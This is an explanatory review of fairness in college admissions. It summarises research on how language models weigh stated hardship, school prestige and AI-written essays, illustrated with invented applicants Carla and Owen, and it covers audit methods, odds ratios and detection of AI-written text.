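All the standards that refer to applicants who "would succeed" depend on how the college defines success. If a college defined success as future donations, its score could be perfectly calibrated and still favour rich applicants.

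More ordinary definitions also favour different people. First-year grades are higher for students who arrive well taught and lower for those who have to work in the evenings. Using graduation as the measure gives students time to catch up, but graduation also depends on whether they can afford to stay. Contribution to the campus, a profession or a home town may be closest to what many colleges want, but somebody has to judge it, and that person's preferences enter the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn about this problem in criminal justice, where programs predict arrests because nobody can observe all crimes. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, an accurate prediction of arrests will exaggerate that group's risk of offending.

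The definition of success also affects how much the fairness standards conflict. If success means graduating, and 95% of each income group would graduate, the groups have equal success rates and the impossibility result doesn't apply. If success means getting at least a B in calculus, the rates at the same college might be 60% and 40%, and the standards would conflict.

A college also has to decide whether to reward likely success or the difference its offer would make. Nilforoshan and colleagues take into account that rejected applicants may graduate elsewhere. Suppose Owen has a 95% chance of graduating if this college admits him and 93% if it doesn't, while Carla's chances are 85% and 65%. Owen is more likely to graduate if admitted, but admission raises Carla's chance by 20 percentage points and Owen's by two.

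### Fairness when places are limited

A selective college has to reject some applicants who meet its standard, unlike a bank, which can lend to everyone who qualifies. At Harvard, a step called the "lop" removed applicants whom the committee had already voted to admit. An applicant's result therefore depends on who else applied. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* studies how adding a single applicant can change decisions about others.

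Limited places make it difficult to treat even identical applicants equally. If two of them compete for the last place, one has to lose. The rule that Dwork and colleagues propose would give both the same probability of admission, which in practice means a lottery. Many applicants who are nearly tied are in a similar position. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) repeatedly retrained a ranking model on random resamples of the same data. At most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%, so fewer than half of the top places went to the same people every time. For applicants near the cut-off, a model's ranking may reflect chance more than merit.

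A college also has to consider the class as a whole, because students learn from one another and groups such as an orchestra need people with different skills. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the benefits of a diverse student body can justify different standards for different groups, although American law now prohibits different standards by race. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and found that separate cut-offs for two groups produced more graduates and a more diverse class than any of the causal fairness rules they tested.

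A college that selects this way can't judge its fairness one file at a time. Carla's rejection might be reasonable on its own, since hundreds of applicants with similar records were also rejected. But if the college has a good reason for each choice and still admits almost nobody from schools like Tarrow Creek year after year, it should check whether those reasons mostly depend on things that better-funded schools can provide.

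## How language models weigh grades, school names and signs of hardship

Tests suggest that language models often favour applicants whose files state hardship outright, and often give a small advantage to prestigious institutions. Both effects vary widely by model and task, and few of the tests involve undergraduate admission.

### How a counterfactual audit works

In a counterfactual audit of a school's name, staff would send the model two versions of each of several hundred files, one with "Tarrow Creek" and one with "Ashby Hall". They would run each version more than once if the model's answers are partly random. The average difference in score is the effect of the name. If the model gives decisions instead of scores, staff can calculate the flip rate, the share of files whose decision changes.

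A flip rate, the share of decisions that change after an edit, needs a baseline because trivial edits can also change decisions. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared 300 pairs of texts that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and about 5% of the decisions flipped. A 6% flip rate after a change of school name is therefore weak evidence that the name matters. A flip rate also doesn't measure which school the model favors. If changing the school name to Ashby Hall turns five rejections in 100 files into admissions and five admissions into rejections, the flip rate is 10%, but the number of admissions is unchanged.

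Whole-number scores can hide an effect. Suppose a model gives Carla's original file a 55% probability of an 8 and a 45% probability of a 7, and the Ashby Hall version a 70% probability of an 8. Software that always picks the most likely score will print 8 both times. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of nine models in which some biases were hard to see in the printed ratings but showed up in the underlying probabilities.

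Staff also have to decide whether to replace the school profile. If they leave Tarrow Creek's profile in the altered file, the file will describe an Ashby Hall that offers four AP courses. If they replace it, the test measures the combined effect of the name and the school's opportunities. A college that wants contextual review needs both tests. The score should stay the same when only the name changes, but it should change when the profile shows that the applicant had more or fewer courses to choose from.

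Researchers can also invent many applicants who differ in several ways at once, and use regression to separate the effects. They usually report each effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of admission change when one attribute changes and the others stay the same. An applicant with a 20% chance of admission has odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a 33% chance.

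### Hardship and academic performance in 60 colleges

Nghiem and colleagues used regression in their audit of undergraduate admission. They generated 30,000 synthetic profiles, each with an academic record and four clues to socioeconomic status: fee-waiver eligibility, first-generation status, ZIP code and type of high school. They used published statistics to make the profiles realistic, so richer applicants tended to have higher SAT scores and slightly higher GPAs.

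The four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, evaluated the profiles for 60 real colleges, 20 in each of three bands of selectivity. There were 4.8 million prompts for one-word decisions and about 240,000 more for a short explanation followed by a decision.

The table gives the odds ratios for three of the models. The first number in each cell comes from one-word decisions and the second from decisions with an explanation. The prompts gave a range for the college's acceptance rate but not the exact rate.

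| Change in the profile | Gemma 2 | Mistral | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic performance one fifth higher | 2.73 → 2.74 | 2.94 → 1.58 | 2.45 → 2.08 |
| Fee waiver | 2.25 → 3.67 | 2.04 → 1.70 | 1.86 → 2.10 |
| First-generation | 1.89 → 1.38 | 5.75 → 3.54 | 10.30 → 7.22 |
| ZIP-code income one fifth higher | 1.06 → 1.12 | 1.04 → 1.01 | 1.07 → 1.05 |
| Public instead of private school | 0.95 → 0.72 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.84 |

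For the fourth model, Llama 3.1, odds ratios were usable only for the decisions with an explanation. They were 1.69 for performance, 2.10 for a fee waiver and 3.38 for first-generation status.

"Academic performance" here is an index that gives equal weight to GPA and SAT scores and less to activities, leadership and awards. The researchers divided applicants into fifths by this index. Moving up one fifth more than doubled the odds of admission in one-word decisions, but the regression can't show how much of that came from GPA.

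First-generation status had a larger effect than one fifth of academic performance in two of the three models. In one-word decisions, it would raise a 20% chance of admission to 32% with Gemma, 59% with Mistral and 72% with Qwen. A fee waiver roughly doubled the odds of admission in all three models.

The models slightly favoured applicants from richer areas and private schools. In one-word decisions, living in the richest fifth of ZIP codes rather than the poorest raised the odds of admission by 17% to 31%, and attending a public school lowered them by 3% to 5%. These effects were much smaller than those of the two explicit signs of hardship.

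The prompt may explain part of the contrast, because it instructed the models to use only what the profile stated and not to infer missing details. "Fee waiver: yes" states hardship outright, while a ZIP code indicates it only if the model connects the number with local incomes. Consistent with this, about 67% of the models' explanations mentioned first-generation status and 44% mentioned the fee waiver, but only 11% mentioned the type of school and 5% the area.

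The small advantage for applicants from richer areas and private schools may reflect their academic records rather than a preference by the models. The regression adjusted for academic performance only by grouping applicants into fifths, and richer applicants probably had slightly better records than poorer ones in the same fifth.

Suppose Carla and Owen are in the same fifth for academic performance. Carla is first-generation, has a fee waiver and lives in a ZIP code in the second-poorest fifth. Owen has neither sign of hardship and lives in one of the richest. If the effects simply multiply, Mistral's one-word decisions would give Carla

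2.04 × 5.75 × 0.97 / 1.04³ ≈ 10

times Owen's odds. The figure would be about 3 with Gemma and 15 with Qwen. Human committees at Ivy-Plus colleges, by contrast, favoured applicants from the richest families at equal test scores.

A college may want to give Carla an advantage, but the size of that advantage would depend on which model it chose and how it worded the prompt. When the researchers gave Gemma the exact acceptance rate, its odds ratio for a fee waiver rose from 2.25 to 4.15, and its odds ratio for first-generation status rose from 1.89 to 3.12. With Qwen, the same change reduced the odds ratio for first-generation status to 6.96. Because so much depends on a yes-or-no entry, an eligible applicant who didn't request a fee waiver would lose roughly half her odds.

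### What changed when the models gave reasons

According to the study's abstract, asking for reasons amplified the preference for applicants of low socioeconomic status, but the regressions seem to show a mixed effect. The odds ratio for first-generation status fell in all three models, while the odds ratio for a fee waiver fell in Mistral and rose in the other two.

The abstract's claim rests on changes in the models' decisions and on the content of their explanations. In comparisons of decisions on the same profiles, asking for reasons turned rejections into admissions more often for low-SES applicants. In every model except Gemma, it also turned admissions into rejections more often for high-SES applicants. About a third of 60,000 explanations cited hardship as making up for a weaker record. That share is approximate because another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the explanations.

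Such changes can happen while an odds ratio falls. Imagine 100 low-SES and 100 high-SES applicants with equal records.

| | Low SES | High SES |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted in one-word decisions | 40 | 10 |
| Rejections that become admissions | 12 | 9 |
| Admissions that become rejections | 2 | 3 |
| Admitted after an explanation | 50 | 16 |

The low-SES applicants gain more admissions and lose fewer, so the gap between the groups grows from 30 to 34 percentage points. But the odds ratio falls from 6.0 to about 5.3, because the other group's increase from 10 to 16 admissions is proportionally larger.

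Asking for reasons also weakened the effect of academic performance in Mistral and Qwen. It therefore helps to ask how much academic performance a sign of hardship could offset:

fifths of performance offset = ln(odds ratio for hardship) / ln(odds ratio for one fifth of performance)

With Mistral, first-generation status offset 1.6 fifths in one-word decisions and 2.8 in decisions with explanations. The offset barely changed with Qwen, from 2.6 to 2.7, and fell with Gemma, from 0.6 to 0.3. A fee waiver offset more in all three models when they gave explanations. By this measure, the abstract is mostly right, although the size of the change differs greatly between models.

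Some explanations also counted a lack of hardship against the applicant. In 29% of them, the model treated not being a first-generation student as a weakness. One invented applicant to Amherst College attended a private school and had a 3.73 GPA and an SAT score of 1139. Llama's rejection cited, among other things, "a level of privilege that is not aligned with Amherst's values". Nghiem and colleagues consider this a departure from holistic review, which lets colleges give applicants credit for overcoming hardship but doesn't treat a lack of it as a fault.

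The profiles contained no essays, letters, course lists or high school names, and larger models may behave differently. The study is good evidence that a model can give explicitly stated hardship far more weight than staff expect, but its odds ratios don't reliably predict how a current model would treat a full application.

### Whether other models and tasks show the same preference

Some larger models also favour people who appear to have greater need. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, asked five models to act as a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, who differed only in their country. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South, a group of mostly poorer countries, 87% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for GPT-4o.

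These three models responded mainly to national income. If a Global South country was ten times richer, its people's odds of selection were nine to ten times lower. When both people came from equally rich countries, the preference for the Global South was weak or absent, and GPT-4o tended to favor the Global North.

Two small models favoured the Global North. One of them, Llama 3.1, chose the person from the Global South only 30% of the time, although it had favoured first-generation applicants and those with fee waivers in the admissions audit. A model that favours disadvantaged people in one task therefore may not do so in another.

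In a pilot for this study, each model approved every request when it considered them one at a time, and showed preferences only when it had to choose. In admissions, a model might similarly give Carla and Owen the same score separately but consistently prefer one of them in a direct comparison. The effect in admissions could be much smaller, though, because a college would have two full applications, while the professor had almost no information except the country.

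Comparing applicants directly also makes the order of their files matter. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, gave 20 models pairs of documents, including letters from applicants to an elite university, for a range of decisions. When being selected was desirable, the models chose the person listed first 57% of the time. If Owen's file always came before Carla's, he could gain an advantage unrelated to his school. Staff can remove most of this effect by running each comparison in both orders.

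In educational advice, models can favour richer students instead. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found measurable demographic bias in all six models it tested. The models were less likely to link low-income and working-class students with ambitious plans after high school, and they gave affluent students more optimistic recommendations. The bias was strongest when the models had little other information about the student.

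The difference may come from the question the model is asked. A model deciding who should get a scarce place may treat hardship as a reason to help, while one advising a student may treat it as a sign of what the student is likely to do. If so, a rubric that scores Carla's "likelihood of success" could work against her even if the same model would favour her when asked whom to admit. This has not been tested on applications, but a college could test it by changing only the question.

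### How much a prestigious name adds

Most prestige audits have used university names, so they apply more directly to graduate admission and hiring than to Carla's high school. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four models to score otherwise identical candidates for graduate scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health research grants and development projects. Candidates from MIT averaged 7.76 out of 10, and those from the unranked University of Guayaquil in Ecuador averaged 7.46, a gap of 0.297 points (95% confidence interval 0.175 to 0.422).

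A gap of 0.3 points can matter because scores for a given type of candidate were close together, usually with a standard deviation between about 0.4 and 0.9. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is the MIT candidates' average score, half of the MIT candidates would pass, compared with about 31% of otherwise identical candidates from Guayaquil.

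MIT and Guayaquil differ in country as well as prestige, so a second experiment added a prestigious university in Mexico and an unranked one in the United States. Prestige had an effect of 0.185 points and country had an effect of 0.126 points.

For scholarships, the task closest to admissions, the estimated effect of prestige was 0.160 points and was not statistically significant. The estimate for hiring was also 0.160 points, but it was significant because it was more precise. The scholarship estimate is therefore too imprecise to show whether prestige affected how the models judged students.

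Howell and colleagues found a smaller but consistent effect in peer review, where researchers judge one another's papers. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten published papers and attributed each to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. Papers attributed to the little-known universities received quality scores 1.0% lower when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as a reviewer. As a reviewer, the model also recommended rejection slightly more often for these papers (7.2%, up from 6.7%), a difference that was barely statistically significant.

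These papers were identical, so the university's name provided no further information about their quality. In an admissions audit, an effect of the school's name is not necessarily an error, because an applicant's school can help a reader interpret a grade. But the college would need its own records of past students to justify the size of the effect.

A model can also associate prestige with the wrong traits. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model generate CVs for their invented academics. The model gave tenure, a permanent post, far more often to those at prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at American institutions that do less research. A model could make a similar mistake about high schools, for example by assuming that a famous school grades strictly.

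The effect is sometimes visible in what a model writes. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's paper reviews often cited a lower-ranked affiliation as a possible concern and never mentioned a higher-ranked one. Another model, QwQ-32B, mostly rated authors from higher-ranked institutions more favourably, but in a few cases it mentioned a lower-ranked affiliation and gave that author the higher score.

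Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) studied hiring in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*. They had 12 models score how well résumés matched job descriptions, changing the candidate's name and replacing the college with an Ivy League college, a historically Black college, a women's college or a lesser-known one. The college affected scores more often than gender or race did. In Meta's Llama family, the share of occupations with a significant college effect rose from 20% to 40% between versions 3 and 3.1, so a newer model is not necessarily less sensitive to the school.

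The school effects were at or near zero in GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. But the researchers used a regression method that sets small effects to exactly zero. The published coefficients also compare the Ivy League only with historically Black colleges and women's colleges, so they don't show how these two models treated graduates of lesser-known colleges. Models don't always favour the more prestigious school, since some older ones scored graduates of historically Black colleges higher than Ivy League graduates.

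### Newer models and admission decisions

Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on short invented cases from ten fields. Changing a credential or its source, such as replacing "MIT" with "State University", flipped 5.8% of decisions on average, while changing names and other demographic details flipped 2.2%. Credential changes flipped 2% of decisions with Claude Opus 4.6, 4% with Gemini 3 Flash, 6% with GPT-5.2 and 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these rates are close to the 5% of decisions that trivial edits can flip.

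When the models made admission decisions directly, almost none of the decisions flipped. This is the most encouraging result for newer models, but each model judged only ten admission cases per kind of change, or about 110 across all the models. Even if no decisions had flipped, the true flip rate could have been nearly 3%. The cases were also short and required a yes-or-no decision, which can hide a change in the underlying score.

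The result in education was worse when the researchers split the task so that the model extracted facts from the case and a fixed rule then made the decision. The flip rate for credentials rose from near zero for direct decisions to 12.2%, well above the 5% baseline. In hiring, the same change reduced the rate from 10.9% to zero.

This is probably because some of the "facts" required judgement. For example, a model might have to record an applicant's academic preparation as "strong" or "moderate", with only "strong" applicants admitted. A famous school name might move a borderline applicant from "moderate" to "strong", and the rule would then admit someone it would otherwise have rejected. The name is much less likely to affect a GPA copied from a transcript. Staff who use a fixed formula should therefore test the extracted entries as well as the final score.

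### Whether prestige matters more for weaker records

None of these studies varied a student's GPA and the school's rank together. Doing so would show whether a model treats a school's name as a small bonus for everyone or relies on it mainly when grades are weaker. The closest evidence is a third experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, which varied both the candidate's university and the journal that published their work.

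| University | Published in *Nature* | Published in a little-known journal |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 6.23 |
| University of Guayaquil | 7.82 | 5.69 |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The journal affected scores far more than the university did, by an average of 1.94 points compared with 0.34. The university's name had more than three times as much effect for candidates with the less impressive publication. This may be because candidates with the more impressive one already scored near 8, which left less room for MIT's name to raise their scores. But if the same pattern held in admissions, a school's name would matter most for applicants near the cut-off, where a small difference is most likely to change the decision.

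A college could check this by having the model score four versions of each file. Carla's would combine a GPA of 3.6 or 3.8 with Tarrow Creek or Ashby Hall as her school. If the higher GPA raises her score by 0.6 points on average, and changing the school to Ashby Hall raises it by 0.3, then the change of school has the same effect as an extra 0.1 of GPA. Staff could compare that result with their records of how students from each school had performed.

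### Why an audit of names can miss school bias

Many audits change only the applicant's name, to suggest a different race or gender. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of job candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history and differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose candidates with typically White names for interview 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Every model from 2024 or later showed no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in the opposite direction.

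This design can't detect school bias because both candidates in a pair attended the same school. If a model adds a full point to every Ashby Hall student's score, both members of an Ashby Hall pair get the point and neither member of a Tarrow Creek pair does, so the audit finds a gap of zero. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found that the university had a significant effect on their models' scores, but personal names did not.

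The omission can also hide racial bias in the overall results, because a bonus for well-known schools can act as a proxy for race. A college that buys a scoring tool with a "bias audit" should therefore ask which details the audit changed. It should also ask which model version the auditors used, because the gaps Gao and colleagues found differed greatly between versions.

### Whether instructions can prevent the effect

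The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore the school's name, but none of these studies tested that. The closest evidence concerns race and gender in hiring, and it suggests that instructions that work in a simple test can fail in a realistic one.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The models showed little bias in simple prompts. When the researchers added the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups despite the instructions against bias. Any gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

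An admissions prompt would probably include similar details, such as the college's name, its mission and its acceptance rate. A college should therefore test an instruction in the full prompt it plans to use, with real or realistic files.

A school's name can also reveal an applicant's race when staff have tried to hide it. Karvonen and Marks removed personal details from résumés and added membership of an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models' decisions still showed racial bias, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it. The colleges' prestige could explain some of the difference, but the difference shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

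To reduce racial bias, the researchers compared a model's internal activity on texts about Black and White people and found the direction in which the two differed. They then shifted the activity for each new résumé to the midpoint along that direction. This kept the bias below 2.5% in every setting, with little loss of general ability in most models. The researchers did not test the method on school prestige. It also requires access to a model's internal workings, which a college that rents a commercial model normally doesn't have.

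Howell and colleagues recommend removing the information instead. A model can't respond to a name it never receives, and software can delete names more reliably than a human reader can ignore them. But other details may still identify the source. Before the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers with the names removed. Rozado found a similar limit with gender. Removing the gender field from the documents reduced the share of decisions that favoured women only from 56.4% to 54.1%, probably because first names still revealed gender.

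Deleting a school's name also removes context that could help Carla. Staff could replace "Tarrow Creek High School" with relevant facts, such as four AP courses, no physics teacher for two years and an average SAT score of 1080. This resembles the French auditors' proposal to hide the lycée's name and show committees how strictly it marks. The college could then run a counterfactual audit by adding the name back to some files. If the scores change, the model is responding to something about the school beyond the facts staff included.

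## What AI-written essays do to the rest of the application

Applicants can supply some of the missing context in their essays. Carla, for example, can explain that Tarrow Creek had no physics teacher for two years. But many applicants now submit essays that a language model mostly wrote, so a reader can't be sure whose writing or judgement the essay shows. If readers trust essays less, they may rely more on grades and school names.

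### What essays revealed before ChatGPT

Essays reflected family background long before chatbots. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 240,000 essays that 60,000 applicants sent to the University of California in November 2016. Software grouped words that often appeared together into 70 topics. The mix of topics in an applicant's essays explained 16% of the variation in household income, features of style such as punctuation and word length explained 13%, and SAT scores explained 12%.

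Applicants who wrote more about time management or tutoring groups tended to come from poorer families, while those who wrote more about questions, books and research tended to come from richer ones. Essay topics explained 49% of the variation in SAT scores, and a clear link remained among applicants with similar incomes. A college that drops the SAT but keeps the essay therefore keeps some of the same information, including some that reflects family advantage. But Alvero and colleagues did not study how readers rated the essays, so their results don't show that richer applicants received higher essay ratings.

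Essays also weakly predict how well students will do in college. *The topography of thought* found that students whose application essays covered a wider range of ideas later had slightly higher college GPAs. The link held in fields such as engineering and nursing, where grades depend less on essays, so professors rewarding the same kind of writing probably doesn't fully explain it.

### AI essays at a public policy school

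The most detailed evidence on AI-written essays comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), a study of 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Applicants wrote at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words each. From 2023 they had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

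Many applicants used AI anyway. The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted only those it classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. About 1% of applicants had at least one such essay in the three cycles before ChatGPT's release. The share rose to 22% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. In 2025, it was 69% for international applicants and 39% for domestic ones. With a second detector, Pangram, the overall 2025 figure was 46%. Both detectors avoid false alarms but miss some AI text as a result, so true use was probably higher.

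The essays also improved, at least by the researchers' measure. A language model rated each essay on seven qualities, from grammar to evidence of leadership, and the researchers weighted these ratings to match admissions officers' judgements of a sample of essays. Scores rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially for international applicants. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity. Some of the improvement in content had begun before the release, so AI may not have caused it.

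Applicants who used AI were still less likely to get in. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. This gap shrank to 1.5 points per essay after the researchers adjusted for about 400 pieces of information from the files, including grades, test scores, previous universities and letters, so most of it came from other differences between applicants. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 AI-written essays on average, which makes the average difference about 3.5 points per applicant. Adjusting for essay quality as well raised the gap to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points per applicant, as one would expect if better writing helped these applicants while suspicion of AI hurt them.

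The programme did not use a detector, so any penalty must have come from readers who recognised AI writing or thought they did. To test this, the researchers recruited five of the programme's admissions officers and gave them 100 essays on the same question. Half were AI-written according to GPTZero, and the two halves came from applicants with similar records. Four officers read all 100 and one read 60. They rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written.

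The officers could often recognise AI writing, but not reliably. Given a random AI-written essay and a random human-written one, they would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time. Of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero did not classify about a third as AI.

Raters also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality. Whether GPTZero had classed an essay as AI-written made no clear difference to its rating once the analysis accounted for suspicion. The penalty therefore seems to fall on essays that look AI-written, including some that applicants wrote themselves.

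These results don't prove that using AI lowered anyone's chances. Adjusting for what the files recorded removed four-fifths of the original gap, and something they don't record well, such as how much care an applicant took, could explain some of the rest. The estimate for 2023 alone was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. In the experiment, the officers had to think about AI as they rated each essay, which may have made them harsher than usual. A dull essay may also have made them suspect AI. The penalty could be smaller at colleges that allow AI. The researchers left out the 2025 decisions because the programme had overhauled its process after seeing their findings.

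### Who uses AI in undergraduate admission

Evidence from undergraduate admission is mostly similar. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 first-year applications to a selective American engineering school from 2019–20 to 2023–24. They estimated how much of each essay came from a language model by comparing the essay's wording with older human essays and essays GPT-4o wrote for the same questions.

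In 2023–24, the estimated share of text from language models averaged 10.2% for applicants with fee waivers and 8.0% for the rest. About 40% of each group showed no sign of LLM use, but 22.7% of applicants with fee waivers fell into the heaviest-use category, compared with 18.7% of the others. For some applicants with fee waivers, a chatbot may replace the tutor or essay coach that a richer family would pay for. The estimates are rough, since the same method attributed 3% to 5% of the text to language models in years when applicants could hardly have used them.

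Heavier AI use was associated with lower odds of a favourable decision, which in this study included a place on the waitlist. At an estimated 13% use, where the heaviest-use category began, the odds were 11% lower for applicants without a fee waiver and 22% lower for those with one, compared with similar applicants who showed no sign of use. The poorer applicants, those with a waiver, had lower chances to begin with, so the two drops were nearly the same in percentage points. The average chance that year would fall from 26.3% to 24.0% for applicants without a waiver and from 12.3% to 9.8% for those with one.

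The study did not establish why the odds differed. Measures of vocabulary, length and complexity explained little of the difference. Poorer applicants may edit a model's text less skilfully, or readers may be more suspicious of polished writing when the rest of the file is weaker.

The gap in favourable decisions between applicants with fee waivers and the rest also grew after ChatGPT's release, from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points. AI essays probably explain only a small part of this 3.3-point increase. Estimated use rose by about six percentage points among applicants with fee waivers and four among the rest. Even if AI use entirely caused the lower odds, this difference in use would account for roughly 0.6 of the 3.3 points. The pandemic, changes in testing rules and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race may also have contributed.

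Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, ran 6,000 essays from two application cycles at one American medical school through GPTZero. It rated 12.3% of applicants' main personal essays in 2023–24 as probably involving AI, compared with 2.7% in 2021–22, before ChatGPT. The ratings had no significant link with socioeconomic status, interview invitations or acceptance. But the acceptance analysis included only 79 successful applicants. Within its margin of error, applicants whose essays were rated certainly human could have had anywhere from about half to three times the odds of acceptance of those whose essays were rated certainly not human, so the study could easily have missed a modest penalty for AI use.

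Spies, Ratts and Hagemann advise schools not to use detectors on individual applications. Even a good detector would wrongly flag many honest applicants. At the policy school, GPTZero flagged between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants in the cycles before ChatGPT. At a rate of 1%, a college with 50,000 honest applicants would flag 500 of them.

Applicants also face conflicting rules. *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Common App treats AI-generated content as fraud, while some colleges encourage applicants to use AI to support their own ideas. An applicant could therefore break one college's rules by doing what another recommends. Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income, first-generation applicants, has seen them learn to use AI without guidance.

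### When a language model scores the essay

A human reader may give an essay a lower score if it sounds like AI, while a language model may give it a higher one. The tests closest to admissions review come mostly from exams, coursework and hiring.

The model may reward polish. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the style of answers to mathematics, programming and essay tasks while keeping the content the same. Telling the models to ignore writing style did not prevent bias.

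Older scoring programs can make a similar mistake. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 2,000 essays for the GRE, a graduate admission test. Expert raters, who did not know that AI had written any of the essays, gave GPT-4o's an average of 4.67 out of 6, while the test's scoring engine gave them 5.32. Its developers had calibrated it on human essays, and it overrated text with nearly perfect grammar but shallow content.

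Language models also seem to favour machine-written text. In a 2025 study by Bevilacqua and colleagues, LLM-based essay scorers tended to rate GPT-generated text above human writing (cited in Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, 2026). In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), models rated their own feedback on student work more highly than human experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower.

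In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models write new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. Telling the model to ignore who had written a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced this preference by 17% to 63%.

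Applicants who use AI to write their essays may not need to know which model a college uses to review them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Any extra preference for a model's own text was only about two percentage points and could have been due to chance.

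A model can be right to favour AI text, because the text may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known right answers and found that much, but not all, of models' preference for their own answers was justified. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the evaluator's uncertainty. Neither finding settles whether the preference is justified for admissions essays, which have no right answer. If a college wants to know how well Carla writes, a high score for a model's writing is misleading even when the writing is good.

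A preference for AI text could also have inflated the measured quality gains at the policy school, because a language model gave the ratings. Inflation is less likely for grammar, which the model scored mostly by counting errors.

Where a person and a model both score each essay, as at Virginia Tech, AI writing could lower one score and raise the other. A college can check its own model with a counterfactual audit in which a chatbot rewrites several hundred pre-ChatGPT essays without adding facts.

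### Would weight move back to grades and school names?

Some evidence suggests that AI makes essays less informative, which would give readers a reason to rely on them less. Lee and colleagues found that by 2024 the vocabulary and complexity of essays differed much less between richer and poorer applicants, and between successful and rejected ones, though some of this convergence began before ChatGPT. Inoshita and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,200 admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. In their own experiment, AI revision of 1,375 school essays removed 70% to 78% of the variation in how the essays held together, although asking the AI specifically to strengthen the argument increased the variation in its depth. None of these studies measured whether essays now predict college results less well than before, which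 would be the most direct evidence.

By making essays more alike, AI could also hide some of the clues to family income. AI-written admissions essays most resemble those of male applicants from privileged families, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns*. If Carla and Owen both use a chatbot, their writing styles may no longer show who is richer, though their topics still could.

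Statistics suggests what a careful reader would do with a less reliable essay. If the errors in several signals are independent, the best estimate gives each signal a weight of

(1 / variance of its errors) / (sum of 1 / variance for all the signals)

Suppose the variances are 1 for grades, 2 for the essay and 4 for the school's name. The weights are then 57%, 29% and 14%. If AI doubles the essay's variance to 4, the weights become 67%, 17% and 17%. The school's name counts for more even though it is no more informative.

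Employers have behaved roughly this way. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short-term jobs. In April 2023, the site gave some members a tool that wrote cover letters tailored to each job. Afterwards, the link between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. The link between being contacted and the applicant's reputation score, which is based on reviews of past work, rose by 22%. Letters written without the tool also lost much of their influence, which hurt applicants who still wrote their own. The change may favour established workers over newcomers, but reputation gained weight only in whom employers contacted, not in whom they hired.

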